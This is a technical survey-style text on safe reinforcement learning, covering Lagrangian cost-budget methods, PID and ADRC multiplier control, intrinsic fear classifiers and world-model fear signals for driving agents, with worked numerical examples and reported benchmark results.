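Suppose the junction agent starts with λ = 0, uses a step size of 1,000, and in each round takes whichever action is better at the current λ. Each "go" round exceeds the budget by 0.03 and raises λ by 30, while each "wait" round is 0.005 under budget and lowers λ by 5.

| Round | λ | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 30, 60, 90 | go |
| 5 and 6 | 120, 115 | wait |
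| 7 | 110 | go |
| 8 to 13 | 140, 135, 130, 125, 120, 115 | wait |
| 14 | 110 | go |

From round 7 onward, the agent repeats a cycle of one "go" round and six "wait" rounds. Over a full cycle, the average cost is exactly 0.01 and the average reward is 6.57, the same as for the best policy. But the policy in any single round is wrong, because it crashes at four times the permitted rate in a "go" round and uses only half the budget in a "wait" round.

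A smaller step size does not help much. With a step size of 100, λ stays between 114 and 117 once it settles, but the policy still alternates in the same pattern. The agent also goes in each of the first 39 rounds, instead of only the first four. Multiplying all rewards by ten while keeping the step size at 1,000 has the same effect, because the value of λ that balances the two actions is then ten times higher. To remove this dependence on reward scale, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost's gradient to the size of the reward's. In their tests with a point robot, learning then looked nearly identical when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

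The junction agent switches abruptly, but a neural network changes over many updates, so its cost moves in waves. The multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even when the cost is already falling. λ therefore peaks as the cost returns to the budget, and pushes the cost well below it. Stooke and colleagues observed this delay on the Doggo robot, where the waves in λ were a quarter of a cycle behind the waves in cost. Engineers call a controller that responds only to the running total an integral controller, and this delay is typical of a badly tuned one.

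An adjustable λ can do as well as a fixed one or better, even though it oscillates. Spoor and colleagues trained agents at about 25 fixed values of λ on each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The best value differed between tasks, and values above it lowered the return. The plain update rule matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the two more complex ones. Its agents first learned to earn reward and then came back within the budget, while agents with a fixed λ were more cautious throughout.

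### Guarantees for the average policy and for the last one

Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods concern the average of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that to use this average, the designer would have to store every policy and draw one at random for each use, and the one drawn might exceed the budget by a wide margin. Engineers normally deploy the final policy instead, which these proofs do not cover.

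If a manufacturer gave each car in a fleet one policy from the cycle, the fleet as a whole would meet the budget. But one car in seven would always go at the junction, and its passengers would face four times the permitted risk.

A last-iterate guarantee says that the current policy itself approaches the best one. Most earlier methods with such a guarantee add regularization, which smooths how the policy and the multiplier respond to each other. The randomness bonus in SAC is one example. With α = 1 at the junction, the car goes with probability

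p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.035λ − 4))

A small change in λ now causes a small change in p. With the same step size of 1,000, λ climbs to about 165 and stays there, and p settles at 1/7. In larger tasks the bonus can also change the policy in states where the budget does not matter, so more smoothing is not always better.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the integral controller. In each round they calculate

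λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the budget, I is the running total of Δ, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. Each K sets the strength of its term. The proportional term, K_P Δ, falls as soon as the cost falls, which counteracts the delay in I. The derivative term, K_D ∂, can raise λ while the cost is still below the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost has just risen from 10 to 20, I is zero, and K_P and K_D are both 0.1. Then λ is −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5.

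In one of the harder Doggo tasks, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation in cost for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I up to about 0.1. A large K_I on its own also stopped the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes and the return dropped. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the budget.

Later tests are less favorable. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain rule with a version that had proportional and integral terms only. The percentages show how often the cost was over budget after first reaching it:

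| Task | Over budget, plain | Over budget, PI | Best return, plain | Best return, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached budget | 18.76 | none |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

The comparison used a single setting, with K_I at 0.0001 and the plain rule's step size at 0.035. The low K_I may explain why the agent never got down to the budget in the Goal task. The result is better evidence about untuned PID control than about PID control in general. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID and plain versions even after a lot of tuning. In its car task, the PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

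Tuning is harder with several budgets, because each has its own multiplier and all the multipliers act on the same policy. In a test with several budgets, *LOCU* (2026) found that PID control followed them fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings, including K_I = 0.001.

### Active disturbance rejection control

The cost changes for reasons other than λ, because the agent keeps finding new ways to earn reward and cost estimates are noisy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats all these influences as one unknown disturbance. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from engineering, which estimates the disturbance from changes in the cost and recent values of λ, then adjusts λ to cancel it.

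The controller also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the agent's initial cost and falls smoothly to the budget. If the cost starts at 60 and is initially neither rising nor falling, the budget is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 time units and 26 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in λ at the start, when the cost is far above the budget.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the cost exceeded the budget during training. The lower half of the table includes TD3, an off-policy algorithm similar to SAC but without the randomness bonus.

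| Algorithm and task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box with a car | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, driving a race car to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TD3, pushing a box with a car | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, driving a race car to a goal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The improvement is large in three rows and negligible in the fourth. Even the best of these agents was over budget for about 40% of training. Finished policies went over budget less often. On a swimming robot trained with PPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 28% to 14% at almost the same reward.

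Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid tuning by hand, but their tests only partly support this. On the race-car task with PPO, lowering one gain from 1 to 0.01 reduced the violation rate from 70% to 20%. PID control had a rate of 79%, so ADRC did better at every setting of this gain, but tuning the gain reduced the rate more than switching from PID to ADRC at its worst setting.

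### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the notation used here, the version of Lu and colleagues is

L = J_r − (β/2) max(0, J_c − d + λ/β)² + λ²/(2β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The price of one more unit of cost is now λ + β(J_c − d), as long as this is positive, so it rises with the policy's own cost. A policy that always goes faces a higher price than one that goes occasionally, and a mixture of actions can be strictly better than either action alone.

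At the junction, with β = 10,000 and λ starting at zero, the car goes in 47% of crossings under the best policy in the first round. Lu and colleagues then raise λ by β/2 times the violation, to about 57. In the following rounds the car goes in 31%, 22% and 18% of crossings, and the figure approaches 1/7, or 14.3%, without falling below it. The multiplier λ approaches 114.3, and its distance from that value halves each round.

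They prove that the last policy gets within ε of the best return and of the budget after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². Each round requires solving a full optimization problem, so the total number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁶. By this bound, reducing ε tenfold could take a million times as many gradient evaluations. The proofs cover small tabular problems and a simple class of policies, and the authors leave off-policy actor-critics to future work.

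In a small grid world with a cliff, the method converged smoothly while a standard Lagrangian method kept oscillating. With neural networks on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, so it has not yet shown a clear advantage in complex problems. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a related method with SAC and learns one multiplier per state.

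### Guiding the actor toward safer actions

Liu and colleagues change the actor's training instead of the rule for λ. They attribute much of the oscillation to λ falling once the agent is within its budget, which lets the reward dominate again and the policy drift back over budget. Critics trained mostly on unsafe behavior may also be unreliable once the agent behaves safely.

For each state in a training batch, the SGPC method uses the cost critic to check the actor's proposed action. If the predicted cost is too high, SGPC tries 15 small random changes to the action, or 63 in navigation tasks, and picks the one that best balances a small change against a low predicted violation. An additional loss term then pulls the actor toward that action. This term has its own multiplier, which rises whenever the search finds a safer action and never falls, so the pull returns at full strength if the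 actor starts proposing actions with too much predicted cost again. SGPC only affects training and never corrects an action before the robot carries it out.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25, using 500 episodes per algorithm. On a two-legged walking robot, adding SGPC to SAC-Lagrangian raised the return from 921 to 2,831 and cut the cost from 27.1 to 1.5. On the Half-Cheetah, adding SGPC lowered the return from 3,322 to 2,658 but cut the cost from 195, nearly eight times the budget, to zero.

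SGPC may be too cautious. Its SAC version used at most 58% of the budget in each of the eight tasks. In a navigation task with a budget of 5, its return was 18.7, while TD3 with PID control achieved 22.8 and also stayed within the budget. SGPC's caution could be partly due to a multiplier that never falls.

### Choosing a saved policy

Spoor and colleagues suggest a simpler response to oscillation. They save policies during training and deploy the one with the highest return among those within the budget. This works when the policy changes gradually and passes through good compromises. At the junction it would select "always wait", because the plain update never produces a mixture. The cost estimates are also noisy, so the chosen policy may appear to be within the budget only because of a lucky set of episodes. A designer should measure its cost again on new episodes.

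### A cost critic that underestimates danger

All of these remedies rely on a cost critic or on recorded costs, and the two can disagree. Suppose the junction's critic estimates the collision probability of going at 0.02 when it is actually 0.04. If the algorithm updates λ with the critic's estimates, the car ends up going in a third of crossings on average, because by those estimates this uses exactly the budget of 0.01. The true collision rate is then 0.0167, 67% over budget. In the training curves, the critic's average estimate settles at the budget and λ looks stable, but the recorded cost stays too high.

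Updating λ with recorded costs, as SL-SAC does, corrects this error. λ then rises until the average recorded cost is 0.01, which happens at about 267 instead of 114.3. The critic's estimate of the danger is still wrong, but the larger λ compensates for it.

Raising the multiplier λ cannot make up for a hazard that the critic does not detect at all. If the critic assigns the same collision probability to going and waiting, the actor's objective favors going at every value of λ. The recorded cost stays at 0.04, and λ rises without limit.

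In SGPC, Liu and colleagues partially correct the critic by shifting all its estimates equally so that their average matches the average cost of recent episodes. If the critic's average is 12 and recent episodes cost 20, every estimate goes up by 8. They describe this as a heuristic, since the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time. Because the shift is the same for every action, it cannot reveal a particular hazard that the critic has missed.

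The most useful check is to plot the cost critic's predictions at the start of each episode next to the discounted costs that follow. When the cost is itself a prediction, as with a fear signal, the plot should also show actual collisions.

### A budget that no policy can meet

The Lagrangian method assumes that some policy meets the budget. If the junction's budget were 0.004, even a car that always waited would exceed it by 0.001 per crossing. With a step size of 1,000, λ would rise by 1 every round without limit. The training curves would show a flat cost just above the budget, a flat return, and a λ that rises in a straight line.

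A critic that misses a hazard produces the same straight line. In the plot of predicted against recorded cost, the predictions are too low if the critic is the problem and about right if the budget is. Training an agent to minimize cost alone, as described in the previous section, does not distinguish the two cases if the agent uses the same faulty critic.

The agent does not adjust immediately when the designer corrects the budget. After 10,000 rounds with the impossible budget, λ would be about 10,000. If the designer then restored the budget to 0.01, λ would fall by only 5 per round, and the car would wait at every crossing for nearly 2,000 more rounds. Control engineers call this integral windup. Resetting λ when the budget changes avoids the delay. An upper limit on λ shortens it, but the limit must be well above the value needed to keep the agent within budget, or the agent will settle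 on behavior that exceeds the budget.

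## Learning a fear signal from past catastrophes

A critic can forget a hazard it has learned about. Once the agent avoids accidents, its new data contain almost none, so further training can alter the critic's estimates for dangerous states with no recent accident to correct them. The agent may then drift back into the hazard and repeat the accident. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) calls this cycle a Sisyphean curse. To prevent it, the paper adds a separate classifier that keeps training on old catastrophes and penalizes states like those that came before them. This penalty is called intrinsic fear.

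### How agents forget disasters

This problem arises because a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update for a safe state also shifts the estimates for dangerous ones. If the agent instead stored one value per state in a table, updating one entry would not change the others. A replay buffer only delays the problem. If it keeps the latest 100,000 records, it will contain no crashes once the agent has gone 100,000 steps without one.

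Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found forgetting in an actor-critic called A3C. The agent played the video game Pong, where moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen was defined as a catastrophe. A program blocked every attempt and penalized the agent heavily. In the long run, the agent still attempted the forbidden move about 12 times per 1,000 episodes. Removing the randomness from its policy raised the rate to 79. Turning off learning instead cut it to 3, and doing both brought it to zero. While training continued, the policy's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

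The evidence that replaying accidents more often helps is weak. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) trained a simulated car with PPO, and it still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. When they began some episodes from the starting positions of past crashes, the car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Lipton and colleagues sampled failures from memory more often and found no gain over the ordinary agent.

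### The intrinsic fear algorithm

Intrinsic fear was originally a Q-learning method rather than an actor-critic method. It adds a danger classifier to a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, apart from occasional random actions for exploration. The agent must be able to recognize a catastrophe when one happens, but nobody has to specify in advance which states lead to one.

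When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states on a danger list and the earlier ones on a safe list. The number k is called the fear radius. With k = 20, an episode that ends in a crash at step 100 contributes 20 danger states and 80 safe ones. An episode shorter than k steps contributes only danger states.

After every step, the classifier trains on a small batch of states, half from each list, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safe. Its output d(s) estimates how likely state s is to lead to a catastrophe within k steps. The Q-network then trains on a batch from the ordinary replay buffer, with a changed target:

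y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′)

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′. If s′ is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. If the reward is 8, the best next action has a value of 45, and γ is 0.9, the ordinary target is 48.5. With λ = 40 and a danger score of 0.25, the target drops to 38.5. Here λ is a fixed penalty, not an adjustable multiplier.

The classifier knows nothing at the start, so the algorithm phases the penalty in. At step t it uses

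λₜ = min(λ, λt / T)

where T is the length of the phase-in. With T at one million steps, the penalty has a quarter of its full strength at step 250,000.

Because the danger list never discards anything, the classifier keeps training on accidents that left the replay buffer long ago. Its penalty can steer the Q-network away from such accidents even when the buffer contains none.

### Setting the fear radius

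The radius must give the agent enough time to change course. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short one in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In the successful runs, the classifier's output often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a graded warning. In the others, it rose above 0.5 only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. The researchers then lengthened the radius to 20 so that borderline states could appear on either list and receive intermediate scores.

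A long radius causes trouble early in training. The first Cart-Pole episodes last fewer than 20 steps, so every state goes on the danger list. Training broke down at first, and phasing in the penalty over a million steps prevented this. The target formula suggests how such a classifier could cause problems. If every state has a danger score of 1, the agent loses λ at each further step, while a catastrophe subtracts λ once and ends the episode. Unless the reward for continuing is larger than λ, the agent does best to fail as soon as possible.

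### From Q-learning to an actor-critic

In an actor-critic method, the actor samples the next action a′ from the current policy instead of choosing the action that maximizes Q, so the critic's target becomes r + γ Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′). The actor's loss does not change, so the actor learns about danger only through the critic. Adding λ d(s) to the actor's loss would have no effect, because d depends only on the state and not on the action.

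Hu and colleagues use a fear signal F that depends on the action as well, because they compute it from a world model. It can therefore enter both losses:

critic target = r + γ [min Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′, a′)]

actor loss = E[λ F(s, a) − Q(s, a)]

The minimum is over several critics. The critic's value includes fear from the next step onward, and the actor's loss adds the fear of the present action, so no step's fear is counted twice. An adjustable λ keeps average fear near or below the limit F₀, which turns the fear penalty into a constraint.

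This critic's estimates depend on λ, so it has to be relearned when λ changes. Separate reward and fear critics, following Stooke and colleagues, would avoid this. The fear critic would learn from the target d(s′) + γ Q_F(s′, a′), and the actor would maximize Q_r − λQ_F. This version also works with a classifier that scores only states.

After an actual violation, Hu and colleagues replace the whole critic target with a large negative value, −c*. They choose c* so that every trajectory leading to a violation should rank below every safe one, assuming that an unsafe course of action ends in a violation within H steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and H = 5, their formula gives a c* of about 8.6. However, the derivation subtracts the fear penalty once per trajectory, while the critic's target subtracts it at every step. A car that earns nothing while its fear stays at 1 has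 a value of −9, so in this extreme case an immediate crash would have a higher value than continuing to drive.

A safety critic is another way to score the danger of each action. The critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) estimates the probability of future failure given a state and an action. It learns by dynamic programming, which builds each estimate from the estimates for the states that follow. A safety critic doesn't require choosing a fear radius, but like any other critic, it could forget about failures if they disappear from its data.

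### What the optimal policy is guaranteed to do

A 2018 revision of the intrinsic fear paper added two theorems. Theorem 1 assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is exact, and that return means average reward per step. Let π* be the best policy without fear, and let ε be the share of its steps that it spends in the danger zone. Let π̃ be the best policy once the fear penalty applies. Then

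return of π̃ ≥ return of π* − λε

Suppose π* earns 0.80 per step and spends 2% of its steps in the danger zone, and λ is 0.5. After the penalty, π* scores 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.79. Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalty, it scores at least 0.79 too. The penalty never raises a score, so the actual reward of π̃ is also at least 0.79. With λ = 40, the value Lipton and colleagues used in one of their experiments, the possible loss grows to 0.80. The theorem then guarantees only that the reward is not negative, which is true of every policy.

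The same argument limits visits to the danger zone. Let ε̃ be the share of steps that π̃ spends there. Comparing the two policies after the penalty gives

return of π* − return of π̃ ≤ λ(ε − ε̃)

The left side cannot be negative, because no policy earns more than π*. So ε̃ is at most ε, and the policy that is optimal under the penalty enters the danger zone no more often than π* does. This guarantee is modest, because if π* enters the danger zone often, the theorem allows the optimal policy under the penalty to do so just as often.

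A large λ limits time in the danger zone more tightly when there is a safe alternative. Suppose some policy never enters the danger zone and earns 0.60. Then π̃ must score at least 0.60 after the penalty, and it cannot earn more than 0.80 before it, so λε̃ is at most 0.20. With λ = 40, π̃ spends at most 0.5% of steps in the danger zone, even though the guarantee on reward is empty at that value.

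These limits hold only for the exact optimum. If training stops at a policy whose score after the penalty is 0.01 below the best possible, the limit on danger-zone visits rises from ε to ε + 0.01/λ. With λ = 0.5, a limit of 2% of steps becomes 4%. The theorem sets no limit on catastrophes during learning, and the classifier must see some catastrophes before it can recognize danger.

### What happens when the fear model is imperfect

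In Theorem 2, the classifier is learned from data, and the return lost through its errors shrinks toward zero as the number of training samples grows. A larger λ increases the return lost to these errors. The proof holds only if the samples come from the states that the final policy visits.

The two lists do not meet this condition, because they hold states from every policy the agent has followed. A classifier could be 99.9% accurate on them and still misjudge a stretch of road that only the final policy uses. The 2016 version of the algorithm adds states to a list only when an episode ends, so an agent that stops having catastrophes may never label the new states it visits. An appendix adds an error term to account for changes in the states the policy visits. That term becomes small when the policy settles down, but policies often fail to settle, which is why the algorithm exists.

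The theorem also conflicts with the purpose of the danger list. The list prevents forgetting by keeping old catastrophes that the current policy no longer visits. Discarding them to match the final policy's experience would bring the forgetting back.

The appendix does not address the practice of drawing half of each batch from each list. This omission does little harm if each state is either always dangerous or always safe. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of a balanced batch misclassifies at most 2% of the danger states and at most 2% of the safe ones, so its error is at most 2% in any mixture of the two.

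The same state can precede a crash on one occasion and not on another, and balanced batches then exaggerate the danger. If danger states make up 1% of the agent's experience, balancing multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so a state that leads to a catastrophe once in 100 visits gets a score of 0.5. With a fixed penalty, tuning λ can partly compensate, but the distortion matters more with a fear constraint because a budget of 0.01 on this score would not mean a 1% risk. The designer can correct for this by dividing the predicted odds by 99 before setting the budget.

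### Results on toy problems and Atari games

Lipton and colleagues designed a toy problem called Adventure Seeker to expose forgetting. A player's position on a hill ranges from 0 to 1. The player starts between 0.25 and 0.75 and moves 0.01 left or right at each step, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, but a player who goes past 1 falls off the hill, and the episode ends. The best policy moves right below some threshold and left above it.

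An ordinary DQN quickly found a policy close to this one. But as training continued, it kept switching between that policy and one that always went right, and its rate of falls became constant. With a fear radius of 5, a λ of 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, the ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. Even with the short fear radius, the successful runs failed only a few hundred times over millions of steps. The team also tested a DQN variant that uses the average value of the next actions under the current policy instead of the maximum. It had the same problem in both tasks, which suggests that the maximum in the Q-learning target is not the cause.

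The 2018 revision added experiments on three Atari games. These used a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5, and each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three games. In Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, the ordinary DQN earned no reward in a few thousand episodes, while the DQN with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

The safety results were less encouraging in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and must surface for oxygen. The agent with fear lost fewer lives at first but later traded more deaths for a higher score, and its overall catastrophe rate ended up similar to the ordinary agent's. A fixed penalty allows this trade, whereas under a budget, λ would have risen as deaths increased.

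All these tasks give some warning before a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail where a single action from any state can cause one, because the states just before a catastrophe would look like all the others.

### Learning fear from human stress

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) took their warning signal from people instead of the agent's own accidents. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers, and the pulse there weakens. Four licensed drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while a sensor recorded the pulse in one finger. In one recording, the pulse began to weaken before the driver hit a wall.

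A neural network then learned to predict pulse strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view out of the car. It trained on the first three-quarters of the recordings, and its typical error on the rest was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. Random guesses had an error about 0.21 higher, but this is a weak baseline, since always guessing the average would also beat it. The driving experiments used the network for the driver with the largest error, although the other networks gave similar results.

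The prediction became part of the reward for a DQN:

reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse strength

A weak pulse is predicted for a stressful view, which lowers the reward. The agent had to keep up its speed, travel far from the start, or reach a goal. A collision gave a reward of −10 and ended the episode. Over ten runs per setting, the agent learned faster with a suitable mixture of the pulse-based and task rewards than with either alone, and a mixing weight of w = 0.25 worked well. When w was too low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

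To test whether the network had merely learned to measure the distance to the wall, McDuff and Kapoor also replaced its output with a formula based on the exact distance. The agent earned less reward and had shorter episodes, which suggests that the network captured more than distance to the wall. But they had found that w = 0.25 suited the pulse signal, and the distance formula might have needed a different weight.

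In another test, the weight on the pulse was 1/N in episode N, so the reward came entirely from the pulse in the first episode and 99% from the task by the hundredth. Episodes became longer than with w fixed at 0.25. Intrinsic fear phases its penalty in instead, because its classifier starts untrained, whereas the pulse network is trained before driving begins. Fading the signal out protects the agent early in training, but leaves only the collision penalty to prevent forgetting later.

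### Learning fear from a few examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent about death without making it die first. They tested the agent in Sidewalk, a simulated street seen from a walker's point of view. The agent must reach a goal along the sidewalk. Stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct signal that the road is dangerous.

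The design imitates a parent's warning. A neural network with an external memory trains on 38 short sequences that approach the road and 38 that do not, each three actions long. While the agent explores, the network compares the agent's latest views with the stored examples and estimates the probability that the agent is heading for danger. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a penalty proportional to it. The agent trains with PPO, so the method adds a fear penalty to an actor-critic algorithm but does not set a budget.

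Sanchez and colleagues compared several thresholds with PPO alone and with an earlier method that judges a single image instead of a sequence. The results are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 150 steps per episode.

| Agent | Episode length | Total fear penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear from a single image | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
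| Fear from a sequence, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear from a sequence, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear from a sequence, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

With the two lower thresholds, episodes were 12% and 18% longer than with PPO alone, which suggests that the agents avoided the road somewhat better. At 0.95, the network gave a penalty only when it was nearly certain, and episodes were slightly shorter than with PPO alone. None of these agents learned the task. Their average reward never exceeded 0.001, compared with 0.769 for a method that starts from a policy already known to be good. Sanchez and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO, which explores too little to find the goal often.

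The single-image method made the agent less safe. Its penalty averaged about 0.49 per step, so the agent could reduce the total penalty by ending the episode early. Episodes lasted little more than half as long as with PPO alone. A designer can check for this fault before training the agent by running the fear model on recordings of safe behavior, where its output should stay close to zero.

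## Predicting danger with a world model

The intrinsic fear classifier scores a state by how closely it resembles states that came before past accidents. It gives a car in a risky position the same score whether the car brakes or accelerates. A world model predicts the next state and its cost from the current state and action, so its predictions can differ for braking and accelerating. It can also estimate the outcome of an action the car has never tried in that position, which lets the agent learn to avoid some collisions without experiencing them.

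Suppose a car travels at 8 meters per second toward a truck stopped 20 meters ahead, and chooses an action every half second. If it keeps its speed, it gets 4 meters closer at each step. The predicted cost of the next step is zero, because the car will still be 16 meters away. A program can look further ahead by feeding the predicted state back into the model with another action, and repeating this several times. If the car keeps its speed throughout this imagined sequence, or rollout, it hits the truck at the fifth step. A rollout that starts with hard braking contains no collision.

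Errors accumulate over a rollout because each step builds on the previous prediction, so fear-based driving systems predict only a short way ahead. Averaging the collision probability over the steps can also understate the danger. If a collision is impossible in the first four steps and certain at the fifth, the average is 0.2, even though the probability of a collision during the rollout is 1.

### FNI-RL's imagined adversary

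FNI-RL, the system that the name "fear-constrained actor-critic" comes from, trains its driving agent against an opponent. In notes to the code, TMIS-Turbo calls this technique adversarial imagination and credits two earlier programs, SAC and SMBPO, as references. SMBPO is a safe reinforcement learning method that also uses a learned model.

The world model that Rong and colleagues adopted for Brain-SAD is an ensemble, a group of neural networks with the same structure but separately trained weights. Each network takes in a state and an action and predicts the average next state, the spread of possible states around that average, and the probability of a collision.

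As Rong and colleagues describe FNI-RL, two agents share control. The protagonist solves a constrained problem:

maximize E[total reward], subject to E[total fear] ≤ limit

The adversary maximizes the same total fear and ignores the reward. At every step, FNI-RL combines the two agents' action probabilities and selects an action from the result.

The adversary makes up for a shortage of dangerous experience. Rollouts that follow a competent policy rarely contain dangerous situations. An adversary that steers toward whatever the ensemble rates as dangerous produces such situations far more often, without risk to anyone, since the rollouts are imagined.

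The junction from the opening section shows how an adversary can change the policy. Going earns 10 with a collision probability of 0.04, and waiting earns 6 with a probability of 0.005. The budget of 0.01 lets the car go in one crossing out of seven. Suppose an adversary that always goes controls 10% of crossings. To keep their combined collision risk within the budget, the protagonist can go in only one of every 21 crossings that it controls. If the designer removes the adversary after training, the car has 6.7 collisions per 1,000 crossings, below the 10 that the budget allows, and earns 6.19 per crossing instead of 6.57.

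In this example, the adversary adds a safety margin, but an adversary that is too strong makes the problem impossible to solve. With the adversary controlling 20% of crossings, the combined collision rate would be 0.012 even if the protagonist always waited.

An imagined adversary can find only the dangers that the world model represents. If all the networks predict that nobody ever steps out from behind a parked truck, no sequence of imagined actions will lead to a collision with someone who does.

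### How well FNI-RL drives

The code contains five tasks in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a traffic simulator. In two, the car turns left, either across oncoming traffic or through several mixed streams. The others are a right turn with crossing traffic, a straight crossing through mixed streams, and a long drive to a destination. He and colleagues report that their agent outperformed the others they tested and performed comparably to 30 certified human drivers across a range of dangerous scenarios.

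NTU also reports that FNI-RL had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations, and avoided collisions better than the human drivers when a vehicle suddenly cut in. *New AI System for Self-Driving Cars Learns from Human Fear*, a short summary by Sumability, mentions ten rival systems and an improvement of up to 64% in one test, but doesn't say what the test measured. It also says FNI-RL beat the human drivers on safety, a stronger claim than "comparably" in the paper's abstract.

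Thirty drivers are too few to settle such a question when collisions are rare. If each driver met a hazard once and none crashed, the true crash rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Hu and colleagues give more precise figures because they compared their own system with FNI-RL. They trained agents on 400 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, and tested them on 100 others. In ordinary traffic, FNI-RL collided in 12.4% of the test scenes and completed 83.8% of them. SAC, which has no fear constraint, collided in 21.2% and completed 71.0%. FNI-RL drove only 4% slower on average.

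### How SAGE calculates fear

The world model in Hu and colleagues' system, SAGE (self-aware guided exploration), is an ensemble of N networks. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state and cost, and learns by adjusting this distribution to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.

SAGE averages the networks' cost predictions to get ĉ, the predicted probability of a safety violation. It also averages the spreads of their distributions to get σ̂, its measure of uncertainty, and rescales σ̂ to a range comparable with ĉ. Fear is then

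F = β ĉ + (1 − β) σ̂

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of predicted cost. With β = 0.7, a predicted cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.6, fear is 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from uncertainty. A predicted cost of 0.357 with no uncertainty gives the same fear, although here the model confidently predicts a violation in more than one case in three.

The meaning of the score also changes between SAGE's tests. In the Waymo scenes, the cost is 1 for a collision or for leaving the road and 0 otherwise, so the predicted cost is a probability. In tests with a small ground robot, the cost rises from 0 at one meter from an obstacle to 1 at half a meter. A predicted cost of 0.5 there can mean a predicted distance of 0.75 meters from an obstacle, which may be quite safe.

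### Whether the spread measures ignorance

Hu and colleagues call σ̂ a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. Averaging the networks' spreads is a questionable way to measure this uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict that another car will be 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 meters away, each with a spread of 1 meter. The predictions differ by up to 8 meters, but σ̂ before rescaling is only 1 meter.

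The total variance of an ensemble's predictions has two parts:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their average predictions

In the example, the total variance is 1 + 8 = 9, which gives a standard deviation of 3 meters. Disagreement between the networks makes up eight-ninths of that variance, and SAGE's formula leaves it out. If all five networks instead predicted 14 meters with a standard deviation of 3, the total variance would be the same but σ̂ would be 3. This could happen at a familiar junction where drivers behave unpredictably and more data would not make them easier to predict.

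The average spread may still rise in unfamiliar places, and Hu and colleagues saw average fear increase when they moved the agent to a new route. But a network can make a wrong prediction with a small spread when a situation is missing from its training data, and disagreement between networks is the better warning of such errors. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) measures this disagreement directly with an ensemble of driving world models. SAGE could do the same with little extra computation, since it already runs all the networks.

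### How fear enters SAGE's training

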